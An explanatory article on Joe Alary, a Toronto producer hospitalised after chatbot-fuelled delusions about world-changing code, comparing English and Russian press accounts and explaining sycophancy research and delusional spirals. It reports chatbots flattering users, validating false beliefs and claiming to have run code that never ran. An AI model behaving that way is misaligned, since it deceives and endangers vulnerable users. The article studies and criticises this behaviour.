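# The case of Joe Alary, a Toronto man harmed while relying on a chatbot

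## The case in brief, and what a reader needs to know about chatbots and delusions

Joe Alary is a Toronto television producer, aged 57 according to press reports, who came to believe that he was producing mathematics and computer code that could change the world. The belief grew during long exchanges with a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation, which he had given a name. He lost money and relationships and ended up in hospital. In July 2026, Russian media returned to the case and presented him as a man in love with a neural network. They spell his surname "Alari" and the chatbot's name "Olmi". *Почему люди влюбляются в ИИ* ("Why people fall in love with AI"), in the Moscow newspaper Вечерняя Москва, describes him as trusting the chatbot more than people. Life.ru's *«Цифровая сивуха»* ("Digital rotgut"), published on 10 July 2026, grouped him with an American who had proposed marriage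 to a chatbot and a 63-year-old man who had "married" a computer-generated blonde in a virtual world. Love is a poor description of a case about mathematics and code. To understand why, a reader needs to know roughly how a chatbot works and what a few psychiatric terms mean.

### How a chatbot forms a reply

Chatbots of this kind run on a large language model. A company trains the model on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to give answers that people rate well. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best-known of these chatbots.

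The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A few hundred rounds of this make a reply. If *c* is the text the model starts from and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

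P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *c*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁).

The *c* in this formula is the context, which consists of the conversation so far, any standing instructions, any saved memories, and anything else the software has added, such as web search results. Each token of the reply depends on the whole context and on the tokens before it in the reply.

The formula has no term for truth. The same procedure can produce a sound proof or a worthless one in the same assured prose, and a reader who cannot follow the mathematics cannot tell from the tone which it is. This is still true of current models, although they get difficult mathematics right far too often for luck to explain it. The linguist Emily Bender was talking about an earlier generation of chatbots when she told CTV News that language models "are designed to make things up", and that when the result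 happens to be correct, "that is by chance".

A chatbot can also claim to have run code when it hasn't. "I ran the tests and they all passed" is a common sentence in writing about software, so a model can easily produce it when no program has run. Some chatbots can actually run code. The model writes a request in a fixed format, separate software executes the program, and the output goes into the context, where the next reply can draw on it. The user can usually inspect that output. The amount of code, like the chatbot's tone, is a poor guide to whether the code works. 404 Media describes a man who sent a friend thousands of pages of his ChatGPT conversations, much of it code that did not work, mixed with musings about quantum physics and "tetrahedral structures".

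A user who asks a chatbot whether an idea is real cannot rely on the answer. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who came to believe he had discovered a world-altering mathematical formula, asked repeatedly. ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to a discussion of such cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast. Every reassurance came from the same model, working on a context that already held the earlier ones, so they were not independent opinions. Models also tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This tendency, known as sycophancy, stems from how companies train them.

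### Names, instructions and memory

According to Вечерняя Москва, Alary asked his chatbot at the outset to support him in everything. Such a request becomes part of the context, the text that the model continues when it replies, without changing the model itself. It makes encouragement more likely and a flat "this equation is wrong" less likely. Because companies train models to follow instructions, a line or two can affect much of what the chatbot says afterward.

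A chatbot's name also tends to recur once it is in the context, and the chatbot tends to settle into a way of speaking that goes with it. The result is a persona, which is the name, tone and character that a chatbot keeps up for a user. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), an article in the magazine Toronto Life, reports that Brooks called his chatbot Lawrence.

Users do not always ask for a persona. A woman in southern California who had been using ChatGPT for her writing projects told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that she had never prompted any role play. The chatbot brought up her past lives and named itself Solara. In a Quebec case reported by The Logic, a man's relative thinks ChatGPT chose the name "AlisS" on its own. Both accounts are plausible, because the context includes the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. The model can therefore continue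 using a name from an earlier reply just as if the user had typed it.

An instruction typed into a conversation normally lasts as long as that conversation. Many products also have a settings page where the user can write standing instructions, which the software inserts into every new chat. With saved memory, the software stores notes about the user or searches old conversations, and adds what it finds to the context of a new one. An update in April 2025 let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats in this way. Milton loosely calls this training, but the model stayed the same and only the text it received changed.

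Retraining, by contrast, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The company retrains the model on its own machines, using a large body of examples, and releases the result to its users generally. Some of those examples may come from users' conversations, but a conversation does not change the weights as it happens. Someone who feels that he has taught his chatbot to think, or woken it up, has in fact added text to its context and perhaps to a memory store.

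Вечерняя Москва reports that Alary decided in hospital to delete the chatbot, and calls this the hardest decision of his life. A user can delete this kind of persona's conversations, instructions and memories. The underlying model continues to answer other people, but a new chat without the old text starts without the old character.

### Delusion, mania and psychosis

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with conviction despite strong contrary evidence, and that the person's culture does not explain. For example, a man might believe that his radio is listening to him, and go on believing it after a repairer opens it in front of him and finds no microphone. Radios that eavesdrop, satellites that spy and implanted chips are old themes in delusional thinking, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. A false belief, even a grand one, is an ordinary mistake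 if the person gives it up when shown the error. An amateur who thinks he has proved a famous theorem, but drops the claim when a mathematician shows him the gap, has made a kind of mistake that professionals make too.

Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep, grand ideas and reckless spending. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, the psychiatrist Østergaard (2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He used ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then began asking it about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed a severe manic episode. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. He wrote to several politicians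 about it. These beliefs were delusions of grandeur, in which people overrate their own powers or importance, and of reference, in which they take outside events to be about them. He went into a psychiatric ward voluntarily, though doctors there gave him sedatives against his will. The mania and delusions faded after he left, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Psychosis is the broader term, a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing what is not there) and disordered thinking. The clinical case report *You're Not Crazy* describes "Ms. A", who became increasingly convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital persona she could speak with. ChatGPT gave her a list of his "digital footprints" and told her she was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised.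 She spoke rapidly, jumped from one idea to the next, and had the delusion that ChatGPT was testing her. Rapid speech and racing ideas are also common in mania, which overlaps with psychosis. A manic episode with delusions, like that of Østergaard's student, is an example of both.

### Why "AI psychosis" is a disputed label

Journalists use "AI psychosis" for delusions or mania that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis, as an article from McGill University notes. The article adds that the phrase may be reductive, because chatbots can disturb someone's thinking in many ways. *I applied to be pope*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, treats "AI-induced delusion or psychosis" as a tentative name. But Вечерняя Москва's *Что такое ИИ-психоз и почему он возникает* ("What AI psychosis is and why it arises") said that people in various countries had begun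 to receive the diagnosis, although no diagnostic manual contains it.

One complaint about the word "psychosis" is that it implies more symptoms than most of the cases show. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 cases from media reports. Morrin told Scientific American that the cases showed clear signs of delusional beliefs but no hallucinations, disordered thoughts or other symptoms of a more chronic psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia. Seventeen press reports are limited evidence, because a reporter may well leave out a symptom or never hear of it, and Ms. A's disorganised state shows that the pattern has exceptions. Still, many of these stories involve nobody hearing voices, which is probably what a reader pictures on seeing "psychosis" in a headline.

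The word "psychosis" is not entirely wrong, because clinicians count delusions as a psychotic symptom even when they occur alone. The "AI" in "AI psychosis" may be the more serious problem, since it implies that the cause is established. Researchers still dispute how far the chatbot causes the illness and how far it worsens one that is already developing.

Jutla and colleagues mention an alternative term, "delusion amplification", which emphasizes the growth of beliefs. Testimony for Canadian policymakers from Stanford University (2026) describes what Brooks went through as a "delusional spiral" and adds that people sometimes call this AI psychosis. A delusional spiral is a series of exchanges in which the user and chatbot reinforce and expand a false belief. The term is useful because it describes something one can look for in a transcript without diagnosing the user.

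### Attachment, dependence and delusion

The Russian retellings of Alary's story fail to distinguish love for a chatbot, mental disorder and dependence, which can occur separately. Life.ru opens with his case and then quotes a psychologist, Dmitry Deulin, on people who fall in love with neural networks. Within a few paragraphs, Deulin moves from love to low self-esteem and trauma, then to possible mental disorder, codependency and the decline of the family. His remarks are about people who love chatbots in general and are not evidence about Alary, but a reader could easily take them as an explanation of what happened to him. Вечерняя Москва's article on AI psychosis makes a similar mistake when it introduces mania, delusions and paranoia and then promises to explain the origins of "such dependence".

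Romantic attachment to a chatbot is a feeling and need not involve any false belief. In November 2026, ИноСМИ's *«Не удаляй меня!»* ("Don't delete me!"), a Russian translation of a Guardian article, described people who fall in love with chatbots and experience the break-ups as real tragedies. Such people may know perfectly well that the chatbot is a program, even if their grief is severe and their friends find it all baffling.

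Dependence is a pattern of use in which a person cannot cut down even though the use is doing harm. BFM.ru's *Пользователи нейросетей начали участвовать в собраниях по борьбе с зависимостью от ИИ* (2026) reports that AI users have begun attending meetings based on the twelve-step model used to treat alcoholism. Dependence also doesn't require a delusion. A person can be unable to stop asking a chatbot for advice without believing anything false about the chatbot or themselves.

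A delusion built with a chatbot's help is a belief about the world, and a person can hold it without loving the chatbot or depending on it. People with such delusions do often spend long hours with the chatbot. The Californian woman was spending more than ten hours a day with Solara, and Tom Millar, the man in The Standard's story who applied to be pope, spent up to sixteen with ChatGPT. But Millar's long hours seem to have resulted at least partly from his belief. Nobody else wanted to hear about what he took to be world-changing breakthroughs, he became isolated, and he talked to the chatbot instead.

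The same person can have both an emotional attachment to a chatbot and delusions. Morrin's group found three themes in its cases: romantic or other attachment to the chatbot, revelations about the nature of reality, and the belief that the AI is sentient or divine. A delusion can also be about love, as appears to have happened to the woman in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. NPR's coverage makes the useful distinction between attachment and delusion more clearly than most. Its story about a support group for affected users, also on Michigan Public (2026), uses the phrase "unhealthy emotional attachments or breaks with reality".

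Even Вечерняя Москва, which ran its story on Alary under a headline about falling in love, describes a man who became convinced of his own genius. That conviction is separate from whatever he felt about the chatbot and, unlike a feeling, is something other people can test by checking the mathematics and running the code.

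## What happened to Joe Alary, and where the reports differ

Nobody seems to have published such a check of Alary's mathematics or code. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Alary, who spoke to the American online magazine Slate and to The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi. Landymore's *Man Wakes Up Homeless, Realizes He Fell Into AI Psychosis* retells the Slate interview for the technology site Futurism and gives the fuller sequence of events. Longmore's *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, published in The National in December 2025, quotes Alary only briefly.

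Alary is a secondary figure in both articles. The man in Landymore's headline who woke up homeless is Adam Thomas, an American who lost his job as a funeral director and emptied his savings. Neither journalist reports that Alary lost his job or his home, though a hurried reader could mistake Thomas's losses for his.

### From equations to hospital

Alary told Slate that it started with "messing with math" on ChatGPT. Landymore describes this as the usual beginning, in which someone asks a chatbot for a little help with something harmless. It is unclear which equations Alary was working on, or why. Soon he was having delusions about mathematics and writing code in binges that lasted days. He named the chatbot Aimee. Landymore mentions the name after the coding, but Alary could have chosen it at any point. It is also unclear how much of the code he took from ChatGPT.

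At some point Alary's colleagues at a Toronto morning show emailed to check in on him, though Landymore does not say why. Alary wrote back that what he was working on "could change the world", and suggested that the show do a feature on him. He told Slate that this had seemed "rational and logical" at the time, and that he had expected his colleagues to see his genius. Their reply is not public. His email is the only thing he wrote during the episode that either journalist quotes, and the rest of his account is what he remembered afterwards.

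By the time of the email he had spent nearly $12,000 trying to create the code. He also became involved with an investor who, by his account, threatened to kill him if he did not deliver. Landymore mentions the investor after the hospital stay, but only in passing and without giving the order of events, so the threat may have come earlier. This serious accusation rests on Alary's word, and nobody has named the investor. Neither journalist reports how much the investor put in, if anything, or what Alary had promised in return. If the investor did pay for the project, that would have given Alary a reason to believe in it that did not come from the chatbot.

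Landymore writes that Alary "became manic" and that his worried therapist called the police to check on him. Alary then spent nearly two weeks in an institution. Landymore does not explain whether the officers took him there or whether he agreed to go. It is also unclear why Alary had a therapist, and having one is not evidence of an earlier illness. Neither English article quotes a clinician who treated him, so the words "manic" and "delusions" come from journalists and perhaps from Alary, and are not a published diagnosis.

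Alary later compared the experience to being abducted by aliens. "You sound crazy, so you keep it to yourself," he said. He said grief comes very fast once a person realises that he has been "scammed". His family doctor began treating him for post-traumatic stress disorder.

By December 2025 Alary had joined the Human Line Project, an organisation that supports people after mental health crises involving chatbots and puts them in touch with lawyers and clinicians. He told Longmore that releasing powerful chatbots to the public was like handing a child a power tool and asking them to build a house: "they're going to chop their leg off". He had also become estranged from family and friends, and Longmore does not report whether he has since reconciled with any of them.

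### The missing dates

Neither journalist dates the episode. It must have happened between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and mid-December 2025, when The National's article appeared. A reasonable guess is 2025, because two other members of the support group, Thomas and Allan Brooks, had their crises that year. The length of the episode is just as uncertain, since Landymore describes the time before the hospital stay only as "soon" and "days-long".

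Without a date, nobody can tell which model Alary was using. ChatGPT ran on a series of models during those three years, and they differed in how readily they agreed with users. Longmore's article discusses seven lawsuits over one of them, GPT-4o. The suits allege that OpenAI released it too early despite internal warnings about sycophancy and manipulation. Longmore doesn't say that Alary used GPT-4o, though readers may infer it and it may be true.

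How much the chatbot could remember also depends on the date. If Alary's coding binges came before the April 2025 memory update, he would have had to carry much of the project from one chat to the next himself, by pasting text in or relying on shorter saved notes. After the update, the software could have done more of this for him.

### What he thought he was making

The two English accounts also describe the project differently. Landymore writes that Alary worked on equations and then on code, with the chatbot's help. Longmore doesn't mention mathematics, and writes that Alary was convinced he was helping the model build an advanced "AI brain".

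The two descriptions could easily refer to one project. Code for an artificial brain might well begin with equations, and a person who believed he was building one would expect it to change the world. But neither journalist connects the descriptions, and their accounts differ on who was helping whom. Alary may have thought the work was his own and the chatbot was a tool, in which case his belief was mainly about his own abilities. Or he may have thought the chatbot was building itself a better brain with his help, which would mean he also believed something remarkable about the chatbot. His idea may also have changed over the weeks.

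### How much he lost

The reports seem to contradict each other on the sum of money: Landymore gives nearly $12,000, while Longmore gives "tens of thousands of dollars". Neither specifies the currency, and they may be using different ones, since Alary is Canadian and was talking to foreign journalists.

Currency alone cannot close the gap, however. Between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, a US dollar never bought more than 1.5 Canadian dollars. Suppose that Landymore's figure is in US dollars and Longmore's is in Canadian dollars, which is the combination that brings them closest. Then

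12,000 × 1.5 = 18,000,

and "tens of thousands" ordinarily means at least 20,000. If the currencies are the other way round, the gap gets wider.

More likely, the two figures measure different things. Landymore's is the amount Alary had spent on the code "at that point", around the time of the email to his workplace. Longmore's larger figure is his total loss, which could include later spending, missed pay, debts or money owed to the investor, though no account breaks it down. On this reading, both figures can be right, and the larger one is the better estimate of what the episode cost him.

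Landymore does not specify what the $12,000 bought. OpenAI introduced its US$200-a-month ChatGPT subscription in December 2024, so one person paying for it from the first day until The National's article appeared would have spent about $2,400. Most of the money must have gone on something else, such as computing time, equipment or other people's work.

Longmore's "family and friends" is the most specific description available of the relationships involved. Neither English article mentions a wife or partner, or a romance that ended. This matters for the Russian versions, which mention the loss of "personal relationships" (личных отношений) in a story about love.

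| | Landymore, from Slate | Longmore | Вечерняя Москва | Life.ru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Not given | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Chatbot's name | Aimee | Not given | Olmi | Olmi |
| Belief | His code could change the world | He was helping to build an "AI brain" | He was a genius | Not given |
| Money | Nearly $12,000 spent on the code | Tens of thousands of dollars lost | Financial collapse | Lost money |
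| Relationships | Not given | Estranged from family and friends | Lost personal relationships | Lost personal relationships |
| Hospital | Nearly two weeks in an institution | Not mentioned | In hospital, length not given | In hospital, length not given |
| End of use | Not given | Not given | Deleted the chatbot in hospital | Not given |

### How the story became one about love

Life.ru got the Russian version from the Moscow newspaper Вечерняя Москва. Its article links to the newspaper's interview with the psychologist Deulin, and its opening closely follows the newspaper's wording. Вечерняя Москва wrote that Alary's story "stirred the world" and that he turned out not to be alone. Life.ru used the same Russian verb to say that the story stirred "the world community", and also said that he was not alone. The two articles are therefore one source for the facts of the case. The English coverage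 shows little sign of such a reaction, as Alary gets a few paragraphs in articles that lead with another man.

As the story spread, reports said less about the mathematics. In Landymore's account, Alary has equations, code and a plan to change the world. Вечерняя Москва's summary keeps the idea that he was a genius, but says the chatbot convinced him of it. Life.ru leaves out the genius idea too. It reports that Alary trusted a chatbot called Olmi and lost his money, his relationships and his health, but doesn't explain what he and the chatbot were doing together. Without that explanation, a reader would naturally assume a romance, especially as the article goes straight on to two men with virtual brides.

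Russian grammar may have contributed a little to the suggestion of romance. The word for a neural network, нейросеть, is feminine, so a Russian writer naturally calls it "she", and in Вечерняя Москва's sentence about Alary's genius, "she" convinces him. The pronoun implies nothing about romance. The newspaper also calls the chatbot his любимица, a feminine word for a favourite or darling, which a Russian might use of a daughter, a star pupil or a cat. The word conveys fondness but doesn't say that he was in love. The headline, about why people fall in love with AI, does imply that he was.

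Alary does not describe himself as in love with the chatbot in either English article, though he gave it a woman's name and may well have been fond of it. Everything he is reported to have done, including the coding, the email and the dealings with an investor, is consistent with his believing he had invented something.

### Two claims without an English source

Вечерняя Москва reports that Alary asked the chatbot to support him in everything and that he decided in hospital to delete it. Neither detail appears in the two English articles.

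Neither detail is implausible. Plenty of people ask a chatbot to be encouraging, and a hospital stay is a likely time to give one up. There is also a hint that the newspaper used a source besides the two English articles. It mentions Alary's age and lost relationships, which appear only in Longmore's article, and the hospital and a name for the chatbot, which appear only in Landymore's. A Russian writer could have combined the two articles. But both journalists give Alary very little space, and a longer interview with him could have included all of these facts and the two extra details. Someone may also have added the two extra details in the retelling, to give the story a beginning and an end.

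The first claim matters more. If Alary did ask for support in everything, then he had requested some of the encouragement he received, and his case is weaker evidence of how ChatGPT treats users who don't give it that instruction. If he didn't, the claim unfairly places part of the responsibility on him. An explanation of his case should not depend on the claim until an interview or a chat log confirms it.

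Details of the deletion matter less to understanding what went wrong, but they could help explain how Alary came to realise he had been "scammed". Landymore reports that he realised this at some point, but doesn't say what prompted it. He could have realised it in hospital and deleted the chatbot as a result, or deleted it first, on advice or out of exhaustion, and understood later. It is also unclear how much he deleted, and whether he closed his whole account.

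### Aimee and Olmi

The spelling "Alari" comes from transliterating "Alary" into Russian and back. Russian writes the name as Алари, and anyone converting that to Latin letters without having seen the original will end it with an *i*, so the spelling does not indicate a different man.

"Olmi" is odder, because a Russian who heard the name Aimee would write Эйми or Эми. Somebody may have misread it. A chatbot's owner, or a journalist, might write the name as "AImee", with a capital *I*, to emphasize the letters "AI". In many typefaces a capital *I* looks exactly like a small *l*, so "AImee" can be read as "Almee". A Russian translator who gave the first syllable the vowel of the English word "also" would then write Олми, or Olmi.

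No source confirms this. Landymore prints the name as "Aimee", with a lowercase *i* that readers would not mistake for an *l*, so the misreading would have to come from another text that used a capital *I*. That text could be a longer interview behind the Russian version, but the interview is also conjecture, so it gives this explanation little support.

### What nobody has published

The record of Alary's case is his own account, as journalists have shortened it. Slate and The National both spoke to him, so both rely on the same witness. They also both spoke to Thomas, who belongs to the same support group, so the journalists may well have found the two men through it. Agreement between the English articles shows little more than that Alary tells his story consistently. This is no reason to think he is making it up. He has gained little from the story that anyone would want, and much of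 it is embarrassing.

Other people could confirm parts of Alary's story. The therapist and the family doctor know when and how he fell ill, and the hospital has records. His employer has the email. The investor, if anyone could find them, would know what Alary had promised. None of these people has spoken publicly in these accounts, which is to be expected, since clinicians owe their patients confidentiality and a decent employer does not discuss an employee's breakdown with the press.

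OpenAI does not appear to have commented on the case either. Longmore quotes the company as saying that cases involving mental health are "tragic" and that it has taught the model to calm such conversations and guide people towards professional care, but these statements do not mention Alary. Longmore reports that Brooks is suing the company, but mentions no lawsuit by Alary. A lawsuit by Alary could put his chats and OpenAI's response to them in public court filings.

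The chats would settle more of these questions than any witness's account. A user can download his ChatGPT conversations as a file that includes the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply. With that file, an outsider could date the episode, identify the model, and find out who named Aimee and whether Alary asked for support in everything. He could also see whether ChatGPT ever told Alary that his mathematics was wrong, and what Alary wrote next. A programmer could run the code. If Alary did delete the conversations in hospital, he may no longer have them.

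*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, with his permission, and found that OpenAI's own safety tools had repeatedly flagged the messages ChatGPT was sending him. Only OpenAI could now find out whether the same tools flagged what ChatGPT wrote to Alary, if it still has the messages.

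## Why a chatbot agrees with its user

Sycophancy comes mainly from how a company trains the model, which gives it a general tendency to agree, and from the text of a particular conversation, which can then strengthen that tendency.

### How training can reward agreement

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so the company trains it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Preference training usually comes next. People pick which of two answers to the same message they prefer, and the company uses many thousands of these choices to build a preference model, a separate program that scores any answer. The chatbot then writes practice answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

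In the commonest version, a preference model that gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B) predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred by a rater, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%. The scores are based only on the raters' choices. Suppose a man submits a flawed proof, and one answer points out the gap while the other calls the proof elegant. Some raters will miss the gap, and some will find the praise more pleasant. If this happens often enough, praise earns a higher score than it deserves, and the training then pushes the model towards praise, even if nobody at the company intends it.

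Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in real preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, which conflicts with preferring agreement only when the user is wrong.

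Earlier tests had mostly shown models echoing opinions that users stated outright. Sharma and colleagues tried more ordinary tasks on five chatbots of the time. The chatbots gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%. One chatbot could correctly name John Donne as the author of "Song", but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her.

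For some years, researchers mostly blamed preference training for chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that explanation is incomplete. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning material, so some of the sycophancy may still have come from it indirectly.

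*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, examined three sets of human preferences. In all three, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the agreement was often deserved. Worryingly, the margin was 23.4 points when users made unsound moral claims on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers. For such claims in a dataset that drew raters from five countries to capture diverse values, the margin was slightly negative.

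Preference training can therefore reward agreement, but it is probably not the only reason chatbots agree with users. Yang and colleagues argue that this puts more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the training material, and less on users' tastes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training that went wrong in this way is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT began uncritically praising almost any idea, and users reported that it supported delusions.

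OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful evidence of a bad answer, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

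OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Its standard evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company later called this "the wrong call".

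By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to change ChatGPT's standing instructions, which was quicker than retraining the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block a release. OpenAI had admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that trying to be supportive can have "unintended side effects", and that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

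The withdrawn update was in use for less than a week, and nobody has published a date for Alary's episode, so there is no basis for connecting the two. The reversal also did not rid ChatGPT of sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", and it came from the same kind of training.

### What a request for support adds

A user can unintentionally make a chatbot more inclined to agree. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave the same models either ordinary instructions or instructions to be more sycophantic. With ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported what the user was already inclined to do, compared with 77% when it was told to be more sycophantic. The researchers were trying to produce flattery, so a user who just asks for encouragement may get a smaller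 effect.

Support can also easily turn into agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write a marking scheme for supportive answers, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position. When the researchers trained a small model on this scheme, it wrongly agreed with users about six percentage points more often than a model trained on the opposite scheme.

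Chatbots may agree more with users even without being asked to. In another experiment, the same researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user directly before a question, much as a chatbot's memory feature might. Wrongful agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, with a rise of 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and almost none for Claude 4.6 Opus. A description of somebody else made little difference. The models also wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

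A person who asks for support, as Alary may have done, is not usually asking to be told that false things are true, and a well-trained chatbot should be able to distinguish the two requests.

### Why "is this real?" is a weak check

Allan Brooks's case began when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi for his son. The conversation led to the supposed discovery of a mathematical framework that could break the codes protecting the internet. He told CP24 (2025) that he had been very skeptical and had kept asking for "some sort of reality check or grounding mechanism".

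A chatbot that has already praised an idea is more likely to reply "yes, this is real" than to suddenly retract its praise. Neither reply is good evidence about the idea, because the answer can depend on whether the user sounds convinced or doubtful. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), earlier work by Laban and colleagues found that simply asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

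Some arithmetic shows how badly a reasonable person can go wrong. Suppose a user gives his idea a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, which is odds of 1 to 99. He assumes that the chatbot praises 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of praise if the idea is good divided by the probability of praise if it is bad. On his assumptions that is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so each endorsement makes the odds nine times better. After three independent endorsements they are

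(1/99) × 9 × 9 × 9 ≈ 7.4,

or a probability of about 88%.

In fact the chatbot praises 90% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones. The true likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and three endorsements give odds of

(1/99) × 1.125 × 1.125 × 1.125 ≈ 0.0144,

or about 1.4%.

| Endorsements | What he concludes | What he should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 45% | 1.3% |
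| 3 | 88% | 1.4% |

He started with a modest estimate and did the arithmetic correctly. His only error was about how often the chatbot praises bad ideas, and he had no easy way to find out the true rate. Someone who shows a chatbot only his own ideas, and believes in all of them, never sees it praise an idea he knows is bad.

The calculation also assumes that the three answers are independent, which they are not in a single conversation. The likelihood ratio for the second answer must compare how likely the chatbot is to repeat its praise for a good idea with how likely it is to repeat its praise for a bad one. If both are close to certain, the ratio is close to 1 and the second endorsement adds almost no evidence. In the extreme case, where repeated praise is certain either way, three endorsements count as exactly one. The user's estimate should then stay at 8.3% on his own assumptions,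 and at 1.1% on the correct ones.

Independence matters even more when a user asks repeatedly. Fifty independent endorsements, even from this flattering chatbot, would raise a 1% chance to about 78%, because small pieces of evidence add up, while fifty repetitions of one endorsement would raise it only to 1.1%. Starting a new chat helps somewhat because it removes the earlier praise from the context, but the same model may repeat its mistake.

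A flattering chatbot's criticism deserves more attention than its praise. The chatbot in the example criticises 10% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, so one criticism halves the odds that an idea is good, and it would take about six independent endorsements to restore them. But a user who gets one discouraging answer among many encouraging ones will be tempted to treat it as a glitch.

### Delusional spirals in a perfect reasoner

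*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether only careless or credulous people fall into a delusional spiral, using simulated users who always apply Bayes' rule correctly.

In their model, a user wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

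1. The user voices an opinion, choosing between the claims at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion that the user has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
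4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

At first the simulated user takes every reply to be impartial. Each report therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in the false claim once she has heard twelve more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this happened in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. Every level of sycophancy tested, even π = 0.1, made it significantly more common, and when every reply was sycophantic it happened in half of all conversations. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused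 spirals, but fewer. Sycophancy caused more because a slight lean towards the false claim makes the user more likely to voice it, which brings more support for it and increases the lean.

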